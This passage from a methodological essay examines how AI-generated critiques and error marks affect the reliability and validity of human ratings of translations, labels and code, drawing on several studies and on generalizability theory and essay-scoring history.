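|---|---|---|
| Two translators, direct scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Two translators, scores calculated from marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same translator on two occasions, direct scores | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same translator on two occasions, scores calculated from marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

Zouhar and colleagues accept that the AI marks account for the higher agreement on scores calculated from marks, since those scores would match perfectly if nobody edited the marks. They explain the higher agreement on direct scores differently, because the translators chose those scores themselves. In their view, the marks prime the translators to consider the same possible errors before scoring, which makes the direct scores more accurate as well as more consistent.

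Both translators saw the same marks, so their agreement includes critique variance, as the earlier derivation for shared critiques showed. The agreement between one translator's scores on two occasions also includes it, because the marks were the same both times. The true generalizability coefficient for direct scores could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.53, depending on how much the scores would change with a different set of marks.

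Other evidence in the study partly supports the priming explanation. Individual assisted scores correlated better than unassisted ones with separate MQM annotations that other people had made without these AI marks. Raters adopting the same AI mistakes would not usually improve that correlation. The translators also made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually stop checking, but they may have relied on the marks too much from the start.

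Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with nonsense and left the nonsense unmarked. One damaged sentence ended with "the meeting squirrels are never". Each translator rated both the original and the damaged version.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score of the original | 79.5 | 75.8 |
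| Average score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Assisted translators marked more of the planted errors, which is evidence against blind trust in the AI. But their scores separated the two versions slightly less well, perhaps because the AI's other marks had already lowered the original's score, so the nonsense could lower it less. Across the whole study, translators marked an average of 1.63 errors per translation with assistance and 0.45 without it, and their average score was about five points lower with assistance.

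Zouhar and colleagues also found that the assisted ratings ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system, as did the AI marks on their own. They describe this as a sign of bias, because the system that marked the errors was based on GPT-4. But GPT-4's translations may have been the best, so the ranking alone doesn't prove bias. Having translators edit marks from a critic in another model family would be a better test, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend using two different models for this reason.

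The study's test of ranking stability would not detect a bias of this kind. Zouhar and colleagues ranked the translation systems on small samples and checked how often the order matched the ranking from the full data. Assisted scores matched it more often than unassisted ones, which suggests that a project could use fewer ratings. However, their argument assumes that no rating method favours a particular system. A critic that always favoured GPT-4 would make the ranking more stable, because it would add the same error to every sample.

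### Higher agreement with different marks

Riley and colleagues had two translators edit error marks on each news document, giving each translator marks from a different AI system so that neither saw the other's starting point. Working from scratch, the two translators agreed on how two translations of a sentence compared in 51% of cases for Chinese to English and 57% for English to German. When they edited AI marks, agreement still rose, to 55% and 63%. The two AI systems may have made some of the same mistakes, but a single shared set of marks can't explain the increase.

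Riley and colleagues also tested whether the assisted ratings were better as well as more similar. To create a provisional standard without any AI input, they had one translator correct a colleague's marks. They then measured how well a third translator's ratings agreed with it.

| Third translator's ratings | Scores, Chinese–English | Scores, English–German | Marks, Chinese–English | Marks, English–German |
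|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.332 | 0.368 |
| After reviewing their own marks | 0.553 | 0.641 | 0.348 | 0.412 |
| After editing AI marks | 0.552 | 0.630 | 0.375 | 0.428 |

The "scores" columns give the proportion of comparisons on which the ratings agreed, and the "marks" columns give character F1. AI marks brought the ratings closer to the standard on every measure. Riley and colleagues conclude that AI marks improve quality without adding human work, because editing them took slightly less time than starting from scratch.

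However, the translators who edited AI marks had already rated the same translations from scratch, so they were also taking a second look. Reviewing their own marks improved the scores just as much. The AI marks had an advantage only in agreement on the marks themselves. To separate the two effects, some translators would need to see the AI marks on their first reading.

Estimating critique variance requires comparing pairs of translators who edited the same AI marks with pairs who edited different ones. Zouhar and colleagues collected the first kind of pair, and Riley and colleagues collected the second. Subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless because the studies used different critics, instructions and measures of agreement. A single study could collect both kinds of pairs by giving each set of AI marks to two translators.

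The critics also differed in how many errors they marked compared with people. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the AI marked about three times as many errors as unassisted people did. In the study by Riley and colleagues, people marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did, and translators who edited the AI marks added about 170 to 200 new ones for every 100 they received. With a critic that marks many errors, the main risk is that raters will accept false ones, while with a critic that marks few, it is that they will stop looking too soon. Results from one kind of critic may therefore not apply to the other.

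### Suggestions that change the standard

Translation errors are at least partly a matter of fact. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* examined a more subjective task. Its 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 vaccination or local problems and chose labels for the themes. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept a label if at least three chose it.

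On the vaccination excerpts, groups who did not see GPT-4's suggestions chose about 40% of the labels it would have suggested, while groups who saw them chose 81% to 87%. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* then treated the human labels as correct and measured GPT-4's performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the suggestions.

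Llama's score rose almost identically, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the researchers used labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. The two models' labels matched only moderately, with an F1 of 0.62, so the two groups of people may have moved towards partly different answers. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would show how much the result depends on the choice of critic.

The suggestions affected conclusions about the conversations as well as the evaluation of the models. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made a rare motive look common.

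The experiment cannot show which labels were better. The suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* argues that researchers should treat the higher agreement as a good sign only if they have reason to believe the model's labels are more correct than the human ones. Annotators with suggestions failed basic comprehension questions about as often as those without, but the researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers. People can pass such questions and still defer to the model on ambiguous excerpts, where the suggestions matter most.

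### Over-reliance and the form of help

Jain and colleagues had reference answers, so they could measure over-reliance directly. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers defined over-reliance as raters doing worse with help than without it on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, and under-reliance as raters still giving the wrong answer when the AI was right.

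The experiment had ten groups of raters, one without help and nine with different kinds of help. The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, while unassisted raters averaged 69.3%. The table shows how several kinds of help changed accuracy. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
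|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| The verdict with a confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate on sentences where the AI was right, but they lost the benefit on sentences where it was wrong. The opposing arguments seemed to have little influence, perhaps because raters ignored them.

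If the same pattern holds for critiques of code, a critique of the file function would be more useful if it showed the fault instead of giving a verdict. For example, it could point out that the test accepts the path /safedir_private/keys.txt and let the rater decide how serious that is. Adding "major security flaw, 90% confident" might persuade more raters when the critique is right, but it would also do more harm when the critique is wrong. Nobody in this experiment rated code, so the idea needs a separate experiment.

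Jain and colleagues did not estimate variance components, but their majority votes give a rough idea of how many errors the assisted raters shared. In a follow-up with quoted evidence, individual raters were right 75% of the time on the low-confidence sentences, and the majority of about five raters was right 85% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent and all the sentences equally difficult, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall could come from difficult sentences, misleading evidence that several raters saw, or both.

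The effects of help also changed over time. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate overall. The estimated effect would lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

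Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. Some weaker raters may also have left the pool, which would raise the average even if no one improved. In either case, estimates from a pilot with new raters may not hold six months into a project. A developer who relies on assisted ratings should periodically repeat the comparison with unassisted ratings.

Assistance still helped when Jain and colleagues divided the work between the AI and human raters. They accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was high and used a majority vote of human raters for the remaining sentences. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% when the raters voted without assistance, and 91.3% when they saw quoted evidence.

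### Planted errors, false critiques and first ratings

One way to test for over-reliance without reference answers for ordinary outputs is to plant a real fault that the critique leaves out, as Zouhar and colleagues did with their nonsense phrases. Raters who rely too heavily on the critique will stop looking for faults once they have read it, so they will miss the planted one more often than unassisted raters do.

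A false critique tests whether people will accept a fault that isn't there. Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document for each language pair. They chose words that none of three translators had marked, labelled each a major error with a random category, and mixed these false marks with one translator's real ones. Reviewers did not know where any of the marks came from.

| Translations | False marks that reviewers removed | Edited | Left in place | Left in place by the median reviewer |
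|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 82.3% | 4.9% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| English to German | 70.8% | 4.4% | 24.8% | 13.5% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a few reviewers accepted a large share of the false marks. One English–German reviewer accepted 78.8% of them. Each accepted false mark would add 5 points to a translation's penalty. Critique variance reflects only the average response to a critique, so investigators should also report each rater's acceptance rate.

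Both tests probably underestimate how much raters rely on a critic's real mistakes. Nonsense about squirrels is easy to notice, and an error mark on a randomly chosen word is often absurd. A capable critic makes more plausible mistakes, such as exaggerating a minor fault. The best false claims for a test are ones the critic made about other outputs, adapted to fit the new one.

The tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators accepted 84% of AI marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. Including many such tests may make raters unusually suspicious. It is safer to spread a few at random through the session and to check whether ratings given soon afterwards differ from the rest.

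A rating before the critique shows how far each person moved. But people also change their minds when they simply look again, as the translators who reviewed their own marks did. The investigator therefore needs a group that rates twice without seeing a critique. Suppose raters score a correct version of the file function, and one group reads a critique with an added false claim that users can overwrite files, although the function opens them only for reading. Invented results might look like this:

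| Between the two ratings | First score | Second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 5.8 | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| A critique without false claims | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 |
| The same critique with the false claim | 5.8 | 4.6 | −1.2 |

The false claim lowers the score by 0.9 points more than the accurate critique does. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, 50 ratings in each group would give this difference a standard error of 0.2 points. Without the "no critique" group, the investigator would overstate the effect of the accurate critique by 50%.

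Asking for a first rating may reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. This is a good reason to use first ratings in routine work if there is time, but results from raters who gave a first rating may not apply to those who see the critique immediately. To study the latter, an investigator can collect first ratings from only a random part of the sample and compare its final scores with those of the rest.

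### Estimating the components together

The most recent experiment is a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (October 2026). Four people read ChatGPT-5.1's critique of a conference paper, noted where they agreed with it, where they disagreed and what it had left out, and then rated the paper themselves. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing. Only two chose to consult the paper itself, so the other two apparently relied on the critique for their information, much as the raters in the psychiatric study relied on the interviews. Because the trial used one paper and one critique, and collected no ratings before people read the critique, it can't be used to estimate output variance, critique variance or the effect of the critique on each person. The researchers present it as a test of whether the procedure is workable.

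None of the experiments in this section estimates the variance from raters, rubrics, error categories and critiques together. The closest analysis, *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025), compared human and AI ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. Sixty-three trained people had rated videos of the lessons. The AI ratings were based on transcripts and came from GPT models that worked from written instructions and from smaller models that Hardy had trained on the human ratings. For each item of the rubric, the analysis separated differences between teachers from differences between lessons, parts of lessons and raters.

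These results are another reason not to rely on agreement. On the quality of teachers' explanations, the trained models' ratings correlated at 0.46 with those of a randomly chosen human rater, compared with 0.27 between two humans. But the generalizability coefficient for distinguishing teachers was 0.00 for the trained models and 0.15 for the humans. Hardy suggests that the models had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings in a particular lesson but are not specific to how well a teacher explains things.

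Hardy then used a D-study to predict what would happen if schools combined human and AI ratings. Adding the GPT ratings would make the combined score less reliable than the human ratings alone. Adding the trained models' ratings could improve reliability on some items. In one example, a single administrator who observed two lessons with the models' help would match two administrators who each observed five, with 80% fewer human observations.

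These predictions apply to ratings that people and models produce separately. The human raters never saw the AI ratings, so the analysis has no component for critiques and cannot account for people moving their scores towards the model's. Running the same D-study on assisted ratings would require new data, with more than one critique per lesson and several people reading each critique.

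## Do narrow error categories gain reliability and lose validity?

Narrow error categories sometimes make ratings more reliable and less valid, but neither effect holds in general. Asking raters a narrower question can make them agree more, with or without critiques. Two programmers who disagree about the overall quality of the file function may still agree that its path test has a security flaw. A score based only on such questions could leave out much of what makes code good or bad. However, translation researchers have found higher agreement after dropping error categories, and a narrow score can track overall quality better than a broad one.

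### How narrowing can reduce validity

In 1982, Michael Kane used generalizability theory to explain the trade-off. Standardizing a measurement, for example by giving everyone the same task, removes differences that would otherwise act as random error. But the scores then generalize only to measurements made under those conditions, and the people who use the scores usually care about a wider range of conditions. Kane treated reliability as generalization over the standardized conditions and validity as generalization over the wider range.

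Suppose raters without detailed instructions each look mainly for one kind of fault, such as security flaws or unreadable code. Outputs are better in some respects than in others, and this accounts for 0.20 of the 0.60 remainder variance in the running example. If the investigator tells everyone to look for security flaws, that 0.20 affects all ratings of an output in the same way, so the apparent output variance rises from 0.50 to 0.70. In the table, overall quality means an output's average over raters who together look for every kind of fault.

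| | Raters look for different faults | All raters look for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.455 | 0.636 |
| Correlation with overall quality, one rater | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| Generalizability coefficient, four raters | 0.769 | 0.875 |
| Correlation with overall quality, four raters | 0.877 | 0.791 |

With one rater, the new instructions raise the reliability coefficient but don't change the correlation with overall quality. They lower that correlation when there are four raters, because raters who look for different faults cover more of the output together than raters who all look for the same one.

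Narrower instructions may also reduce other errors, since checking for one kind of fault is easier than judging everything at once. If the rest of the remainder falls from 0.40 to 0.10, the correlation with overall quality becomes 0.791 for one rater and 0.830 for four. A single rater now does better with narrow instructions, but a panel of four still does worse.

In 1954, Jane Loevinger described another way that reliability can reduce validity and named it the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) illustrates it with an example that Tucker published in 1946. If all the questions on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one question passes them all. The only possible scores are zero and full marks, so the test cannot measure differences among those who pass or among those who fail.

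A checklist for AI outputs could have the same defect. Suppose it has ten yes-or-no questions that each amount to asking whether an output is better than the median. If quality is normally distributed and each answer depends equally on quality and on noise, the total score has a reliability of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.89 with quality. Without the noise, the reliability rises to 1.00 but the correlation falls to 0.80, because ten identical answers contain no more information than one. Questions that set different standards, such as whether the code runs, whether it is correct and whether it is secure, would avoid this.

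The paradox may be rare in practice. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient is the wrong measure here. The paradox still occurs with a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, but under fewer conditions. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it affects real tests.

Leaving out part of what a test should measure is a more common problem. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this construct underrepresentation. The opposite problem is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something the test should not measure, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading skill. Messick thinks every assessment has both problems.

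Huynh and colleagues used two rubrics for the same set of school essays. The holistic rubric covers awareness of the audience, which the analytic one omits in favor of the conventions of written English, which raters using the holistic one must ignore. Anyone who thinks good writing includes both would find each rubric incomplete.

Narrow categories can therefore improve validity if they remove more irrelevant than relevant variance. A security score ignores readability, but it may also be less sensitive to an output's length or confident tone. Messick warns that people often disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, readability matters to whether the file function is good code, but not to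 whether it is safe.

### Accuracy, style and overall quality

The earlier example of accuracy and style scores can now show what a narrow score gains and loses. The calculation combines two quantities:

correlation with overall quality = correlation of universe scores × √(generalizability coefficient)

The first is the correlation the score would have with overall quality if there were unlimited raters. The second reduces that correlation to allow for rating error.

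Suppose accuracy and style matter equally, so overall quality is the average of their universe scores. That average has a variance of 0.25, and its covariance with accuracy is (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. The universe score for accuracy alone therefore has a correlation of 0.25 / √(0.40 × 0.25) = 0.791 with overall quality. The average of both universe scores has a correlation of 1, because overall quality is defined as that average.

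| | Accuracy alone | Average of accuracy and style |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of universe scores | 0.791 | 1 |
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Correlation with overall quality, one rater | 0.645 | 0.745 |
| Generalizability coefficient, four raters | 0.889 | 0.833 |
| Correlation with overall quality, four raters | 0.745 | 0.913 |

Rating only accuracy is more reliable but less valid than rating both criteria. One person who rates both criteria does as well as four people who rate only accuracy, and no number of raters could raise the accuracy score's correlation above 0.791.

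The narrow score wins if raters disagree enough about the part it leaves out. If the error variance for style is 2.00 instead of 0.60, the correlations with overall quality are:

| Raters | Accuracy alone | Average of accuracy and style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.803 |

The style scores add more noise than information with one or two raters, but averaging across three or more removes enough noise to make them worth including. In this example, using accuracy scores alone is better when the error variance for style exceeds 0.60 × (number of raters + 1).

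The narrow score also has an advantage if the omitted criterion adds little new information. With a correlation of 0.25 between the accuracy and style universe scores, a single rater does better to rate only accuracy once the error variance for style exceeds 1.20. If the correlation were 0.90, that threshold would fall to 0.68.

A narrow category can also correlate better with overall quality than an equally weighted average does, if it accounts for most of that quality. Suppose accuracy matters four times as much as style, and the error variances are the same as in the original example. With one rater, accuracy alone then correlates with overall quality at 0.796, compared with 0.676 for the equally weighted average.

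Giving a noisy criterion less weight is usually better than dropping it. When accuracy and style matter equally, doubling the weight of accuracy raises one rater's correlation from 0.745 to 0.769. Even when style has an error variance of 2.00, giving accuracy five times the weight of style produces a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.645 for accuracy alone. Dropping a criterion makes sense only if rating it takes too much time or makes people worse at rating the others.

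### The dispute over essay scoring

Designers of writing tests argued about the same choice for decades. Diederich and colleagues found that readers disagreed widely about essays. Multiple-choice questions about grammar and usage gave consistent scores but involved no writing, and English teachers protested against such tests.

*The Assessment of Writing Ability*, a 1984 review from the Educational Testing Service, found that essay scores were typically far less reliable than multiple-choice scores, though the two were closely related. People who write well tend to know grammar, so a grammar test can predict writing ability without measuring most of it. Critics answered that the number of bathrooms in a pupil's home also correlates with writing ability. The review reports that multiple-choice tests tended to predict higher essay scores for minority candidates than they received, an error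 that a high correlation across all candidates can hide.

According to the review, essay scores could also reflect penmanship and speed under time pressure, not just writing ability. It concludes that the best tests had both an essay and a multiple-choice section, although this could be prohibitively expensive.

Studies disagree on whether objective tests and essays measure the same ability. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, compared essays, objective questions and paragraph-revision exercises, and could not show that any of them measured anything beyond general verbal ability. But *A Factor Analysis of Direct and Indirect Measures*, a study of 100 foreign university students who were not native English speakers, found that objective tests and holistic essay scores were relatively independent. The correlation between a narrow score and a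 broad one may therefore depend on who takes the test or, for AI outputs, on which models wrote them. If older models that make factual errors also write clumsily, an accuracy score will also reflect style, but this may not be true of newer models.

Coffman (1966), in *On the Validity of Essay Tests of Achievement*, explains when reliability can be used to estimate validity. If the questions on a test are a representative sample of the performance that matters, the scores differ from that performance only because of sampling and reading error. The correlation of universe scores is then 1, and validity is the square root of reliability, as for the average of accuracy and style above. Validity can't be estimated this way for a test of grammar alone, or for a rubric that covers only some of the faults that matter.

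Essay graders also disagreed about whether to mark details or the whole. *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, another ETS study, describes complaints about "atomistic" grading of an exam for American diplomats. Critics thought this method was unreliable and missed the most important aspects of writing, so they saw no gain in reliability to offset the loss of validity.

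Holistic scoring became the main alternative. Its designers also wanted independent readers to agree, and trained them to do so. In 1984, Davida Charney questioned whether this agreement showed good judgment. *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* summarizes the factors that Charney linked to reliability, including peer pressure during training, monitoring and rating speed. Readers who work fast and know that a supervisor will check their scores may settle on features that are easy to see. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes a similar objection that holistic raters read hastily and let first impressions determine the score.

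In a 1993 study, Brian Huot tested part of this criticism by asking readers to think aloud as they scored essays. Readers experienced in holistic scoring made more varied and more personal comments than novices did, so their training had apparently not limited them to a few mechanical checks. But comments are only indirect evidence about scores, and people who become experienced raters may differ from novices in other ways.

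Companies that train people to rate AI outputs could test for the problem more directly by having a large panel of experts without that training score a sample of outputs, then comparing the panel's averages with the trained raters' scores. If training raises agreement among the raters and also brings their scores closer to the panel's averages, it has probably reduced error. If only the agreement rises, the raters may have learned a shared habit.

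In 1994, Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. Moss argued that insisting on agreement between independent readers favours tasks that are easy to standardize, and suggested that well-informed readers could instead discuss a body of work and reach a joint interpretation, much as a hiring committee does. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that validity is possible without reliability if reliability means only correlations between raters or a similar index, but not if it means that the evidence for a conclusion is credible.

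Suppose three programmers score the file function 3, 6 and 6. The one who gave the 3 then explains the bug, and all three settle on 3. Their first scores were inconsistent, but the joint verdict is better than the original average of 5. A joint verdict can still be wrong, though, because a confident speaker can persuade the others of a false claim. Having a second group discuss the same outputs separately would show whether the verdicts depend on who took part.

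### Error marking and overall scores in translation

Machine translation provides the best evidence on how error marking compares with overall scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. For each of two language pairs, they used ten sets of translations, some by people. Six professional translators marked errors with the MQM taxonomy, and six others gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. Crowd workers gave scores on the same scale. The table shows how the human translations ranked under each method, with 1 as the best.

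| Human translation | Competition scores | Crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, first | not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

In the competition scores, one human translation from Chinese ranked below every machine translation. When professional experts marked the errors, both human translations ranked above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd ratings can lead to false claims that machines translate as well as people.

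This is evidence against a general trade-off, because a detailed taxonomy gave what looks like the more accurate ranking. But the taxonomy may not have been the reason, because the professionals who gave only overall scores ranked the human translations in exactly the same way. Most of the change seems to come from the raters' expertise. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also treats the choice of raters as important, along with how much surrounding text they see. Another difference is that the competition's crowd workers compared the Chinese–English translations with a human translation instead of the original.

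The published averages also allow a test of narrower scores. Freitag and colleagues calculated separate penalties for accuracy errors and for fluency errors, such as bad grammar and spelling. The professionals' overall scores came from different people, so they can serve as a rough standard. Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs rank differently under each penalty than under the overall scores. The table excludes one tied Chinese–English pair.

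| Penalty based on | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy errors only | 0 | 2 |
| Fluency errors only | 3 | 6 |

Using only accuracy errors did almost no harm, but using only fluency errors did more. This fits the calculation in which one criterion accounts for most of overall quality, because accuracy errors made up 62% of the machine translations' total penalty for English–German and 70% for Chinese–English. The differences between systems were often tiny, so one or two reversed pairs could easily be due to chance.

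The result applies to averages over more than a thousand segments. For individual segments, the correlation between the professionals' overall scores and their error scores was only about 0.5 (Kendall's tau). Rating noise must explain part of the gap, but some may come from faults that the two methods weigh differently. A taxonomy that is good enough for ranking systems may therefore be too narrow for choosing individual outputs for a training set.

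Freitag and colleagues call the MQM scores a "platinum standard" and judge the other methods against them, so their correlations can't show whether MQM itself is right. Automatic metrics, programs that score translations, provide limited outside evidence. For machine translations from English to German, the metrics had an average Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the MQM scores and 0.44 with the competition scores. Adding the human translations lowered these averages to 0.12 and 0.39. The metrics therefore support MQM's ranking of the machines but not its high ranking of the human translations. The metrics may be wrong about the human translations, since many of them reward similarity to one particular human translation.

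The weights in the formula also need outside evidence. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to separate systems. Neither property shows that five minor errors do as much harm as one major error. Punctuation accounted for 20% of the errors in the English–German data, nearly all of them minor, so a simple count of errors would have made it a fifth of the score. They relied on judgment to give minor punctuation errors a weight of 0.1, because these rarely affect meaning.

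Later work casts doubt on the other half of the claim, that narrow categories improve reliability. Kocmi and colleagues report in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) that annotators using ESA, which drops error categories, agreed more with one another and with their own earlier ratings than MQM annotators did. They were also 32% faster. Scores calculated only from the errors they marked worked less well than the overall scores they gave afterward.

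Zouhar and colleagues found the same order when they checked how well small samples reproduced each method's full ranking of systems. The figures below are for annotators without AI help:

| Method | Match with 10 source segments | Match with 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score after marking errors | 81.9% | 98.5% |
| Score calculated from the same annotators' marks | 78.1% | 97.9% |
| MQM, with error categories | 77.2% | 98.5% |

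The first two rows come from the same people and the same translations, so different raters can't explain the gap. An annotator who gives an overall score can allow for an error that is worse than "minor" but not quite "major", while the formula has to treat it as one or the other. The test measures only consistency, and the comparison with the MQM scores is weaker because they came from different annotators.

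### Agreement about a named bug

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare several critiques of the same code and answer a set of questions about each. One narrow question described a particular bug and asked whether the critique had pointed it out. Contractors agreed far more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

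The contractors rated critiques rather than code, but the reason probably applies to both. Whether a text mentions a known bug is nearly a factual question, while judging overall quality requires weighing a real discovery against false claims and poor style.

Contractors also agreed more about which critique was better overall when the code had a planted bug and the form described it. A narrow question can therefore give raters a common starting point for an overall judgment without replacing that judgment, much as marking errors does for translators.

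The more consistent ratings seem to have produced better critics. When McAleese and colleagues left the code with planted bugs out of the training data, the resulting critics did much worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ordinary outputs. The researchers measured this drop with an automated version of their evaluation, in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters. They suspect that lower agreement between contractors caused the drop.

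But the planted bugs also narrowed what the critic looked for. The basic version of CriticGPT, without the later search procedure, learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. It did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on bugs from ordinary use. This resembles Kane's account, because the training rewarded success on a restricted set of faults. The choice of bugs is a more likely explanation than the narrow question, which was probably not the direct cause because the reward model learned from overall rankings of critiques. A broader selection of bugs might have prevented the problem without reducing agreement.

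Raters who read the critiques may share the critics' blind spots. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases even as they remove human ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could harm the models trained on them. An investigator can look for shared blind spots by having unassisted raters mark errors in the same outputs and comparing how often each category appears with and without critiques. A category that nearly vanishes when raters see critiques needs checking by hand, because either the critics miss those errors or the unassisted raters marked errors that weren't there.

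### Testing for a trade-off in one's own data

The answer depends on the outputs, the raters and the taxonomy, so a study that uses error categories should collect enough data to test its own categories. An easy first step is to add an "other" category and ask raters to describe each error they put in it. The severity of these errors matters more than their number. If "other" contains 3% of all marked errors but a quarter of the major ones, the taxonomy is missing something important.

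In the translation data of Freitag and colleagues, "other" held only 0.5% of the English–German errors and 0.1% of the Chinese–English ones. About 5% of the "other" errors in English–German and 4% in Chinese–English were major, compared with 12% and 47% of all errors, so the taxonomy seems to have missed little that the raters considered serious. This was partly because, after a pilot, the researchers added a category for passages too garbled to mark. But a small "other" category is not conclusive evidence of good coverage, because raters may force unusual faults into a vague category. One English–German rater used "awkward style" heavily, while another hardly used it.

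The investigator should also collect overall scores for the same outputs, preferably from different raters with different critiques, so that neither a halo effect nor a shared critique makes the two scores look more alike than they are. Outputs with few marked errors but low overall scores are worth reading closely. For example, the code might be correct and well written but solve the wrong problem, which a taxonomy of coding errors could easily miss.

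A low correlation between the two scores may only reflect rating noise. To correct for this, the investigator divides it by the square root of the product of the two generalizability coefficients:

correlation of universe scores = observed correlation / √(coefficient of error score × coefficient of overall score)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40 with one rater for each score, and the coefficients are 0.67 for the error score and 0.40 for the overall score. The correlation of universe scores is then 0.40 / √(0.67 × 0.40) = 0.77. The two scores are much more closely related than the observed correlation suggests, but they would not be equivalent even with unlimited raters.

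This correlation can't show which score is better. The error score may leave out something important, or the overall score may reward something irrelevant, such as length. Deciding between these explanations requires a criterion that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. For code, it could be the time another programmer needs to make each output ready for use. Automated tests would take less work, but they mostly measure correctness, so they would favour an error score that does the same.

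The investigator then correlates each score with the criterion, and divides by the square root of that score's own coefficient to remove the effect of rating noise. The criterion contains noise too, but this lowers both correlations in the same proportion. Invented results might look like this:

| | Error score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient, one rater | 0.67 | 0.40 |
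| Observed correlation with the criterion, one rater | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| The same correlation without rating noise | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Predicted correlation with three raters | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Predicted correlation with eight raters | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Here the error score is the better choice with one rater per output, and the overall score is better with eight. With three raters, the two are almost equally good. If the error score had the higher correlation even without rating noise, the narrow score would be both more reliable and more valid, so there would be no trade-off.

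A study of 60 outputs is too small to reliably detect the gap of 0.05 in the example, because the difference between the two observed correlations would have a standard error of about 0.12. With 600 outputs, the standard error would be about 0.04. Adding raters would not help much, because the main limit is the number of outputs with a criterion score.
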